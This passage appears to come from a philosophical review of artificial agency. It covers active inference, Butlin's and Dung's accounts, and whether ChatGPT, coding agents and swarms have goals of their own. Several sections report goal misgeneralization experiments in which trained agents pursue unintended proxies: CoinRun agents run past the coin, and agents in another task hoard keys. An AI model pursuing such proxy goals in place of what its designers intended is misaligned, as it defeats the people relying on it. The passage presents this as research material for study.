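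*Refinement of Active Inference agency ontology*, a forum post about the paper, predicts that many people will dislike calling even advanced reinforcement learning reactive while calling fairly primitive active inference agents sentient. It advises readers to ignore the labels and look at what each kind of system does. This is sensible, especially since some reinforcement learning programs also plan with a model of their environment.

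In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) use a similar idea to rank systems by how far into the past or future their models reach. Evolution and the weather can be described as minimising free energy, but neither has a model of what would happen if it acted differently. In their account, an agent in the fuller sense has such a model, and its goals are future states that it may or may not bring about.

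This separates a thermostat from a planner better than empowerment does, but planning further ahead doesn't make a system's goals more its own. A driverless taxi that plans a whole route has a much deeper model than a bacterium, but the bacterium has the better claim to a goal of its own.

Da Costa and colleagues' theory has the same gap. They derive expected free energy from assumptions about physical systems, chiefly that a sufficiently detailed description of an agent's environment fully determines the agent's responses. They conclude that any reinforcement learning agent that meets these assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit set of predictions and preferences. One example they cite is PID control, a standard method for keeping machines at a setpoint. If we can attribute preferences to such a controller, having preferences in this sense does little to set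 a system apart. They also consider it a safety advantage that the user can write the agent's goals into its world model.

A simulation by Friston and colleagues shows that the grade depends little on where a goal comes from. It imitates a 2022 experiment in which living neurons in a dish controlled the paddle in the video game Pong. The experimenters couldn't reward the neurons, because nobody knows what would work as a reward for them, so they sent the neurons unpredictable noise whenever the paddle missed the ball. The simulated version starts with no knowledge of the game and no goal of hitting anything. As it learns to avoid the states that lead to noise, it begins to "look as if it is playing Pong". Hitting the ball is at most a subgoal, and the agent has it only because the researchers tied misses to noise.

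This agent played well on a small court of five by six squares but struggled on a harder one of eight by four. Friston and colleagues gave it a set of end states, those in which the paddle meets the ball, which made it intentional by their definition. It then mastered the harder court in under three minutes of simulated play.

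## The game-playing agent that ignored the coin

Friston and colleagues gave their Pong player a goal by writing a set of end states into its model. Engineers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning have less direct control over its goal. They choose what to reward, but the trained network may pursue something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. One of them uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, showing it only the pixels on the screen. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.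 They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It could still dodge enemies and jump over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it because the coin is in the way, so a success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's practice at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

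This behaviour fits both "reach the wall" and "keep moving right". To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

The training method produces an "actor", the part of the network that chooses moves, and a "critic", the part that estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. In a typical test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor carried on past that point.

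Even "ignored" may overstate what the agent did. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined CoinRun agents and found signs that their internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent doesn't prefer the end of the level to the coin, just as someone who walks past a banknote without seeing it doesn't prefer the far end of the street to the money.

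### Three candidates for the agent's goal

The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but the agent ran to the right. Designers can also reward something other than what they want, which is a different failure. If they had given the agent a point for every step to the right, it would have scored very well by running past the coin, and the fault would have been in the reward. In the real experiment, the reward was correct and the agent scored badly.

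Langosco and colleagues ran two other experiments that help to separate the candidates:

| Task | What the designers wanted | What they rewarded in training | What the agent did in new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Reaching a coin at the far right | Ran to the right |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
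| Maze with coloured objects | Not settled | Reaching a yellow line | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line |

In the keys task, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that hunted for keys did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them, and sometimes got stuck trying to pick up the pictures of keys the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys began as a subgoal, since only the chests gave reward, but the agent came to treat it like a final goal.

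In the maze, the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designers meant it to collect lines, and the training levels don't settle whether they meant lines or yellow things. So "what the designers rewarded" may have no definite meaning outside the situations in which they gave the reward.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely lost by using a method from Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well a goal and an input-output rule predict the agent's path. They count an agent as having the wrong goal if the goal predicts the path better and the agent earns little reward, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't define how little. In a small grid world, the method correctly classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed and a confused path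 as not goal-directed. They didn't apply it to CoinRun because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal therefore rests on its skill at getting past obstacles as it moves right.

### The same reward can produce different goals

A little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. When 2% of the training levels in CoinRun had a randomly placed coin, the agent was far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

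Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. If scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce that mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. In two of their three experimental environments, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

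Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such mazes. In the cheese task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. The method is less reliable when the adversary has to estimate the best possible score. In the keys task, one version that used estimates did worse than ordinary training.

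All the mice in the cheese task earned the same reward for reaching the cheese. Some learned to go to the cheese and others to the corner, depending on which mazes their designers chose for training. The reward rule alone therefore doesn't determine what a trained agent will pursue.

### Butlin's argument that feedback creates goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning nevertheless gives a system goals, and that supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the right answer for each input. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels for each picture, and an algorithm compared the result with the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet's answer had no effect on which picture came next.

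In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number that doesn't reveal what the best action would have been, and each action affects the next situation. A good action may earn nothing at the time. One common method, Q-learning, handles this by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

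$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

The algorithm passes credit back along the path to a reward. In a made-up corridor, for example, two steps to the right lead to a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. On the first trip, the estimate for the second step rises to 5. On the next trip, the estimate for the first step rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, although that step has never led directly to a reward.

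Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour counts as action only if learning shaped it. A bird whose visual system responds to red pellets may learn to peck when it sees one, partly because that response correlates with the presence of a pellet. But the image classifier AlexNet also meets Dretske's conditions. Training connects some of its patterns of activity to the label "panda" because those patterns correlate with pandas. AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent, so Butlin adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later.

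Both kinds of training create functions, much as natural selection does. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to reproduce. Similarly, AlexNet's panda pattern survived training because it led to correct labels. But neither a heart nor AlexNet is an agent. Butlin thinks a goal belongs to a whole system, and that a system has one when we can explain its outputs by how they tended to increase reward over an episode of interaction.

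This condition has sensible results in several cases. It excludes a robot programmed to walk through a particular maze, because the robot learned nothing. It also excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Butlin would count it in the account's favour if the condition covered most animals and excluded most other organisms, presumably including the bacterium.

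The hardest case is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation. Butlin says the copy is not an agent. Yet MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the two networks the same score, and even their weights could in principle be identical. Butlin accepts that one of two identical networks could be an agent and the other not. The original steps right because doing so led to reward, while the copy steps right because it was trained to match the original. That is a real difference in how they came to act, but it is hard to see why it should matter to someone who wants to predict what either network will do.

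Butlin also counts a system as an agent after engineers have stopped training it, since past learning still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues don't count a fully trained policy as an agent, because it no longer adapts.

### Whether the network has the goal of getting reward

If Butlin's account applies to the CoinRun agent, the agent's goal is greater reward, because training preserved the outputs that contributed to it. The agent would then be failing to reach its goal when it runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues would instead say that it is successfully pursuing a different goal.

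There is some reason to side with Langosco and colleagues here. In his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin himself explains that in this kind of training the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it changes the weights but not how the network handled that input. The reward explains why the network acts as it does, much as past reproductive success explains why people like sugar, but the network doesn't detect it or aim at it. The reward is also a poor guide to what the agent will do once the coin and the wall are in different places.

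*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a forum post, goes further and objects to the word "agent". It argues that calling every trained network an agent assumes an answer to the question of which training procedures produce agents. The post recommends the neutral word "policy" instead. Butlin's argument for "agent" concerns the network's history, but two networks with the same kind of history can work very differently inside.

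### Acting for reasons with a model

Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it stores how good each action is but not what the action leads to. A "model-based" system learns what each action leads to and how much reward to expect there, then uses this to choose what to do. The R-Max algorithm, for example, keeps one table of expected next states and another of expected rewards, and looks a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes a more powerful system, MuZero, which learned a model of each game it played and used the model to plan, reaching superhuman strength at Go and chess.

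In 2023, according to Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin argued that model-based systems act for reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reason for an action is a fact that counts in its favour, given the agent's goals.
2. That an action leads to a state with high reward is such a fact.
3. A model-based system represents facts of this kind and uses them to choose.
4. It therefore acts for reasons.

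Dung objects that this shows only what psychologists call goal-directed control. The brain also calculates the outcomes of muscle movements to control them, but a person can't reflect on those calculations, and they don't seem to be her reasons for anything. Dung holds that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs it can combine flexibly and can consider its reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether a simpler system could also act for reasons.

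The comparison with muscle control has some force, but requiring reflection would be too strong. Davidson's woman who switches on the light acts for a reason without stopping to endorse her desire to see. She has a belief that she could use for other purposes, which the muscle calculation perhaps lacks. If she wanted darkness, the same belief about the switch would lead her to leave it alone. A model-based system has this flexibility on a small scale, since its table of consequences can be used with any set of rewards. Animal psychologists have a test for this flexibility.

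### The outcome devaluation test

Since Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson's work with rats, psychologists have used outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts because of what the action will get it. The procedure has three stages:

1. The animal learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make that food less attractive. They let the animal eat its fill, or they follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill.
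3. The animal gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces any food.

An animal that presses because it expects the food should press less from the start now that it doesn't want the food, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. Experimenters have to withhold the food in the third stage, because otherwise a habitual animal could learn to press less from the unpleasant result.

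According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt to the change, but heavily trained rats keep doing what they did before. A recent experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found that mice also adapt after limited training. The mice pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour of drink they had been working for than after 45 minutes with a different flavour, which shows that they weren't pressing less just because they were full.

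*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* reports that, after the injections, rats pressed the lever that used to produce food as much as the control rats did, but visited the food tray less. The reduced visits show that these rats had learned the food was bad, so a failure to learn this can't explain why they kept pressing.

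*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) connects this distinction to the one in machine learning. Goal-directed action is at the model-based end of what is probably a spectrum, and habit is at the model-free end. To see why the two kinds of system should behave differently, suppose that pressing a lever produces a pellet worth 10 and pulling a chain produces sugar water worth 6. Overfeeding then reduces the value of pellets to 0.

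| | Model-free system | Model-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Stored after training | Lever: 10. Chain: 6. | Lever leads to pellet, chain leads to sugar water. Pellet: 10. Sugar water: 6. |
| Stored after overfeeding | Lever: 10. Chain: 6. | The same links. Pellet: 0. Sugar water: 6. |
| First choice in the test | Lever | Chain |

The model-free system has nothing that connects the lever to pellets, so overfeeding can't change its estimate of the lever's value. The estimate falls only when the system presses the lever and gets no reward. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, five unrewarded presses take the estimate from 10 down to 5.9, and the system switches to the chain. But it would also switch after five presses if pellets had kept their value, since it is responding to the empty tray. This is why experimenters compare animals for which the food has lost its value with animals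 for which it hasn't. The model-based system starts with the lever if the food has kept its value and switches to the chain immediately if it hasn't.

### What the test would find in CoinRun

Nobody seems to have run this exact test on the CoinRun agent, but the result is fairly predictable from its design. Suppose the programmers stopped training and changed the game so that reaching the right-hand end lost the agent 10 points. The agent would keep running right, because its weights are fixed and it never receives the score as an input. If training continued, its behavior would change only after it had lost points many times. Its running is therefore closer to a heavily trained rat's habit than to action guided by the value of an outcome. Similarly, when the wall was permeable, the actor ran past the place that the critic valued most.

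This doesn't contradict Butlin's account of goals, which deliberately covers habits as well as goal-directed action. But it weakens the case for saying that the CoinRun agent wants to reach the end of the level. The agent adjusts to obstacles, but nobody has shown that its behavior would change if the value of reaching the end changed.

A network trained with a model-free method may still contain a model. *What capable agents must know*, a forum post about a paper, extends a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that agents with sufficiently general abilities must contain a world model. The post adds that no such theorem can prove that an agent distinguishes between states if its tasks never test the difference. CoinRun's training levels never tested whether the agent could tell the coin from the end of the level. Even if the agent has a hidden model, it may not choose actions by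 the value of the outcomes the model predicts, so the devaluation test would still be worth running.

Conversely, a system with fixed weights isn't necessarily acting from habit. In algorithm distillation, which Butlin mentions, a network receives past observations, actions and rewards as part of its input, so it can change what it does in response to rewards while its weights stay fixed.

### Counterfactual models as the essence of agency

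In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) treats something like the model-based system's ability as the essential property of agency. He defines an agent as a system that can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which represent what would happen if it acted in one way or another. He calls this property "super-explanatory", which roughly means that it accounts for the other features typical of agents. The definition draws on computational neuroscience and is meant to cover both artificial and natural agents.

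The model-based system in the lever example has this ability, since it represents both that the lever would produce a pellet and that the chain would produce sugar water. Q-learning also stores a number for actions it doesn't take, but that number represents how good the action would be, not what would happen. Comparing the criteria on several systems gives these verdicts:

| System | Learned which actions lead to later reward (Butlin) | Chooses by the current value of outcomes | Models what its possible actions would lead to (Davoody Beni) |
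|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| R-Max, after learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T-maze agent | No | Yes | Yes |

The T-maze agent gets a "no" in the first column because it didn't learn how the maze works; its researchers supplied the model. It ranks plans by expected free energy, but Butlin doesn't count planning with a supplied model as enough for agency.

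A criterion based on abilities has the advantage of still counting the heavily trained rat as an agent, though one with some habits. The rat presses the lever without consulting any model, but it can presumably still use one elsewhere. The criterion also doesn't depend on whether a system learned from feedback or from a record. It is less convincing as an account of all agency, because it probably excludes the bacterium, which adjusts its swimming without representing the alternatives. Someone who accepts the enactive account would say that the criterion identifies a sophisticated way of pursuing goals but leaves the goals unexplained. A chess program that searches through possible moves also has the ability, but winning is its goal only in the sense that its programmers specified what counts as winning.

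### A goal that nobody intended

The CoinRun agent seems to be a counterexample to the idea that AI systems pursue only the goals people give them. Nobody wanted it to run past the coin, so the wishes of a designer or user can't be what makes that a goal. This might suggest that the goal belongs to the agent.

But a thermostat with a drifting sensor might keep a room at 23°C when its owner has set it to 20°C. It is doing the owner's job badly. Nobody wants 23°C either, yet we wouldn't say that the thermostat has acquired a purpose of its own. The CoinRun agent may be a more elaborate case of the same thing, and its skill isn't evidence that it has its own purpose. Skill does make the mistake more worrying because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

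Whether a goal is one's own does not depend on whether it matches what evolution or training selected for. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, although evolution selected for reproduction. But a woman who did want as many descendants as possible would want what evolution favours, and that goal would still be her own.

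Nicholas Shea's account of purposes is about what else ownership requires. The devaluation test suggests one place to look. A pellet loses its value to a rat that has eaten its fill because the rat has changed, whereas it loses its value to R-Max only if someone changes the rewards.

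## ChatGPT, alone and with memory and tools

Changing what R-Max pursues requires editing its rewards, but anyone can change what ChatGPT pursues by typing a sentence. If a user asks for a cheerful birthday poem and then for a gloomy one, ChatGPT switches immediately, though its weights stay the same. It may have unusually flexible goals, or it may have none and only continue text in the way its training favours. The ChatGPT product now includes memory and tools, so it is easier to consider the chat model alone first.

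### The enactive verdict on the chat model

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025) tests language models against individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry, the conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped draw up in 2009. It concludes that a chat model lacks individuality and normativity and has only partial interactional asymmetry.

The model lacks individuality because engineers build and maintain it, and its replies don't make or repair any part of it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The grid of numbers that represents the conversation changes at every step of the calculation, the weights that act on those numbers stay fixed, and the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs.

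A chat model lacks normativity because it doesn't have to do anything to keep itself going. Developers chose the error function that its training reduced, and that function plays no part when the finished model replies. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a chat model can often find the mistakes in its answer when a user asks it to look, but never notices them before then. This observation is out of date, since models that reason at length before they answer often catch and fix a mistake partway through a calculation. But the enactive argument still holds, because a model that gets a sum wrong is no worse off than one that gets it right.

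The evidence for interactional asymmetry is more mixed. The model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it has no memory apart from the text. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a model to think of a secret number. A plain chat model has nowhere to store the number, so if it later answers "seven", it chose seven only when it wrote the word. However, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The model therefore partly creates the conditions it responds to, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this gives it some asymmetry.

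"Transforming Agency" calls ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision but can't set its own norms. ChatGPT is an "interlocutor" because it can hold a conversation and because it stands between people and an enormous body of digitised writing, which makes it "a library-that-talks". Its output is "purpose-structured", because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. When ChatGPT writes a recipe, the steps come in a useful order because the people who wrote the recipes it learned from wanted to make the dish. This is a good reason not to infer that a model has goals from text that looks purposeful.

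### The functionalist reading

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge how much their verdict depends on their enactive starting point, and concede that a functionalist would have difficulty denying that a chat model is an agent. Functionalists define mental states by what they do: how they respond to inputs, affect one another and produce behaviour. In one version of functionalism, having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and knows what umbrellas are for concludes that she should take one. A language model can draw the same conclusion from the same forecast. It can't pick up the umbrella, but it can tell her to, and it has no less contact with the rain than she had when she read the forecast.

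They object that not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. This is true, but it hardly counts against functionalism, because a functionalist can say that a desire and a belief caused the reaching, while only the wind caused the other movement.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros read him as requiring an agent to be capable of some set of actions and to perform them without outside control, which is close to what engineers mean by autonomy. They think the reverse description fits language models better: "(collective) intelligence without agency", where the intelligence is that of everyone who wrote the training text. Part of this dispute is over the word "agency", because Floridi never required a system to generate its own norms. His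 claim that these systems lack intelligence has become harder to defend now that they have solved hard mathematical problems.

### What ChatGPT wants

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view is close to Dennett's and doesn't require the system to be conscious or even intelligent.

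Their argument starts from a puzzle about names. If language models are like photocopiers or libraries, which pass on what people have written, even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human text. But a model can also make up a name for something new and keep using it for that thing, and no human text gave that name its reference. The simple interpretationist explanation is that the model intended to refer to the thing.

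If we accept interpretationism, we can ask which desire best explains what ChatGPT does. Dung thinks that the goal of predicting text accurately best explains the behavior of a language model that has only been pre-trained. It explains a chat model's behavior less well. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", a pre-trained model might continue with four more quiz questions, as many web pages do, whereas ChatGPT answers "Lima". The hypothesis that ChatGPT wants to help the user, within certain limits, predicts this answer, its switch to a gloomy poem and many of its refusals. Writing the poem is then a subgoal, and being helpful is the nearest thing ChatGPT has to a final goal.

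OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be helpful because it wanted a helpful product, so helpfulness looks like a given goal. The fact that the goal concerns what other people want doesn't show this, since a nurse's wish to help her patients also concerns other people and is still her own. Interpretationism attributes desires by how well they explain behaviour, but a borrowed desire to help could explain exactly the same behaviour as a desire of one's own. An interpretationist who has worked out what ChatGPT wants would therefore still need another test to find out whose goal it is.

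In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet important conditions for representation on several philosophical theories, citing research on what happens inside the networks. They find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. This gap is significant because it would be strange to say that a system wants something if rewording the question changes what it pursues.

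In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them. They deny that the models have the right kinds of intentions, and conclude that what ChatGPT writes has no literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald instead start with a new name that seems to refer to something, and consider intentions as a possible explanation. Both arguments connect meaning with intention, and they differ mainly over what it takes to have an intention, which is the old disagreement between instrumentalists and realists.

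### Adding memory, planning, checks, tools and other agents

Barandiaran and Almendros describe five kinds of additions engineers make to turn a chat model into a language agent. Each helps with some criterion of agency, though the enactive norms are the hardest to supply.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. With a notes file, the agent can write down its secret number, so its later answers depend on that earlier choice. This increases interactional asymmetry. It is also a small step towards individuality, since they complain that the bare model isn't even affected by its own activity. But the agent doesn't have to maintain the notes, and if a user copies them to another machine, two agents have an equal claim to be the original.

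Planning began with prompting. In the chain-of-thought method, the model writes out how it will approach a task and then follows what it wrote. In tree-of-thought methods, it produces several plans and evaluates each before choosing one. An agent might write that deleting a folder would break the program but renaming it would not, and then rename it. Such an agent seems to meet Davoody Beni's requirement that an agent model the outcomes of its possible actions. However, everything in such a plan is a subgoal, serving a main goal that comes from the instructions.

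Self-evaluation is the addition that most resembles normativity. The agent compares its result with the goal it received and tries again if the result falls short. A bacterium also changes what it does when it is failing to find sugar, but its own metabolism creates the standard by which it is failing, whereas the agent's standard comes from its user.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that an agent's tools define its "body". They also write that models that process images lack a loop in which a system's actions change what it senses next, and what it senses shapes its further actions. A coding agent has such a loop, because its edits change the test results, which shape its next edit. On their account, the loop would still need a norm of the agent's own.

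Finally, agents can give one another instructions and check one another's work. This removes people from most exchanges, so fewer of the system's actions are direct responses to a human prompt. It also makes it harder to tell where one agent ends and the next begins.

Barandiaran and Almendros judge that these additions increase interactional asymmetry but don't produce a genuine agent. They also say that language models are very limited at complex planning and score far behind people on tests of agentic work. Those remarks are out of date, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They worried that small errors accumulate when nobody is watching. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time. If it caught and repaired nine out of ten errors, it would finish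 with none remaining 90% of the time.

Their main argument doesn't rest on any of this, because it concerns what agency consists of, and they explicitly treat performance as a separate, empirical question. A system that planned flawlessly for a year could still be pursuing someone else's goals, with no need of its own to reach them. How well agents perform therefore neither refutes nor supports the argument, which is only as strong as the enactive account behind it.

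### A profile on five dimensions

Dung proposes describing each system by its level on five dimensions, because he thinks a single yes or no can't capture these differences. He calls two of the dimensions "efficacy" and "intentionality", but "direct impact" and "acting for reasons" are clearer names. The table applies his definitions to a chat model without tools and to a 2026 coding agent.

| Dimension | Minimal level | Higher level | Chat model | Coding agent |
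|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps to predict it | It chooses actions by the value of their outcomes | Minimal, perhaps more | Higher |
| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour | It relies on learning and develops new goals | None | Some |
| Direct impact | It affects the world without a go-between | It acts on the physical world without human help | None | Low to moderate |
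| Long-term planning | It has learned that some steps are useful for later ones | It follows coherent plans over a long time | Low | High |
| Acting for reasons | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | It endorses or rejects those reasons | Unclear | Unclear, with a better case |

A coding agent would probably pass a version of the devaluation test from animal psychology. If its user writes that the client has cancelled the reports page, the agent should stop working on that page immediately, without first having to do some of the work and go unrewarded. It therefore seems to choose actions partly by the current value of their outcomes, although in this case the page lost its value because of what the user said.

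Dung denies ChatGPT even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A coding agent also needs a first instruction, but can then work for hours or start again on a schedule. It is doubtful that this difference matters much, because a timer that sent ChatGPT the word "continue" every hour would also keep it active without human prompting, and adding a timer doesn't seem enough to make it an agent. Dung's higher level of autonomy is more interesting because it requires learning and goals that the designer didn't deliberately supply. A coding agent learns a good deal about a project from its files, even though its weights are fixed. It also comes up with many goals, nearly all of them subgoals, which Dung would count.

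The coding agent's score for direct impact depends on taking Dung's wording literally. He reserves the highest level for systems that act on the physical world without assistance, and ranks systems lower if a person supervises them or they act in a virtual world. An agent that can delete a hospital's records surely has more impact than a robot that stacks boxes, so acting on the physical world seems to be the wrong criterion for the highest level.

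It is harder to judge whether either system acts for reasons. A chat model can defend an answer and withdraw it under questioning, but it may have composed the defence after giving the answer. A coding agent usually writes some reasoning before it acts, and that text is part of the input it uses to produce the action. The written reason can therefore affect the action, as Davidson required of reasons, but this doesn't show that the agent has the flexible beliefs Dung asks for.

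The coding agent scores at least as high as the chat model on every dimension and higher on several, which is Dung's condition for saying one system has more agency than another. The coding agent and the bacterium can't be ranked this way, because the bacterium starts its own behaviour and moves itself about, while the coding agent is far better at planning. This result seems sensible, but no dimension directly measures whose goal the system is pursuing. A coding agent working for a client and a programmer working on her own idea could have very similar profiles.

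*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, uses "robust agency" to mean more than the ability to pursue goals. At the lowest level, a robust agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states, and a rational agent can assess them by standards of reasoning. Long and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough to make a system matter morally for its own sake, even if it isn't conscious, and that some AI systems will have it in the near future. Their levels roughly subdivide Dung's fifth dimension, so the table's least certain row is the important one for their moral question.

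### Which thing would be the agent

All of these verdicts depend on knowing what we are assessing. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, points out that "an AI" can mean the weights, one running copy with its scaffolding, or a persona such as Claude that many models share. He finds that when many copies act together, none of these meanings makes it easy to identify who would be making a deal or whose values are in question.

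Most goals are hard to attribute to a model's weights. Suppose an airline and a passenger use the same model to argue over a refund. The same weights are then used both to seek the refund and to refuse it. We could attribute to the weights only what the two conversations have in common, such as a tendency to help whoever gives the instructions.

A single conversation doesn't have this problem, because the passenger's copy consistently seeks the refund. But a goal often outlasts a single conversation. If an agent works on a program for a week over thirty sessions, a file of notes carries the goal from one session to the next.

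This makes the whole loop of model, instructions, memory and tools a better candidate. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes a language agent as a compound system with the language model as its "executive center". The standard theory of action also favours the loop, at least for someone willing to attribute beliefs and desires to it, because no single part contains everything that causes the action. The loop's general knowledge is in the weights, its task is in the instructions, and what it found out yesterday is in the notes.

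It is unclear whether the loop remains the same agent when its model is replaced. Its developers can swap a GPT model for a Claude model halfway through the week and keep the notes. A company remains the same company when it changes its chief executive, but the model supplies most of the loop's beliefs and all of its reasoning. An enactive researcher would say the question has no firm answer because the loop has nothing like a bacterium's membrane to maintain a boundary.

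### When a swarm is one agent

Many language agents now work in groups, or swarms, and Variengien suggests thinking of coordinated groups as we think of human organisations. The philosopher Christian List, co-author of the 2011 book *Group Agency*, has long argued that some organisations literally are agents. In an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Matija Franklin, published in *Q&A* in October (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List says an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them. A suitably organised company or church can meet these conditions, but a crowd flowing through a square doesn't, however striking its patterns. List calls groups that do meet them the first artificial agents.

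Franklin asked whether the year's incidents with AI agents were early signs of group agency. List responded by discussing how pooling judgments can improve them. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller combined students' multiple-choice exams into a hypothetical student who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better on average than the real ones. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

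Miller's imaginary student has no goals and does nothing, so better performance alone can't make a group an agent. The improvement may also be smaller in a swarm, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

List's conditions separate two kinds of swarm quite well. A company might run a hundred coding agents under a coordinator that keeps a shared record of the program's faults, hands out tasks and rejects work that makes the program worse. This group has a representation of its situation, a common goal and a means of pursuing it, so it plausibly meets the conditions. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) contrasts a swarm that has one owner with agents that bargain for many different people. A hundred bargaining agents might together set the price of hotel rooms without anyone or anything in the group having to aim at that price, which makes them more like the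 crowd.

The conditions don't require a group's goal to come from the group. List is partly interested in responsibility gaps, where harm occurs and we can't trace it to any particular person. The law can hold a company liable and take its assets, but List asks what the corresponding sanction would be for an AI system. A sanction requires the system to have something to lose, which a 2026 experiment tried to give an AI agent.

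### Cass and the mugs

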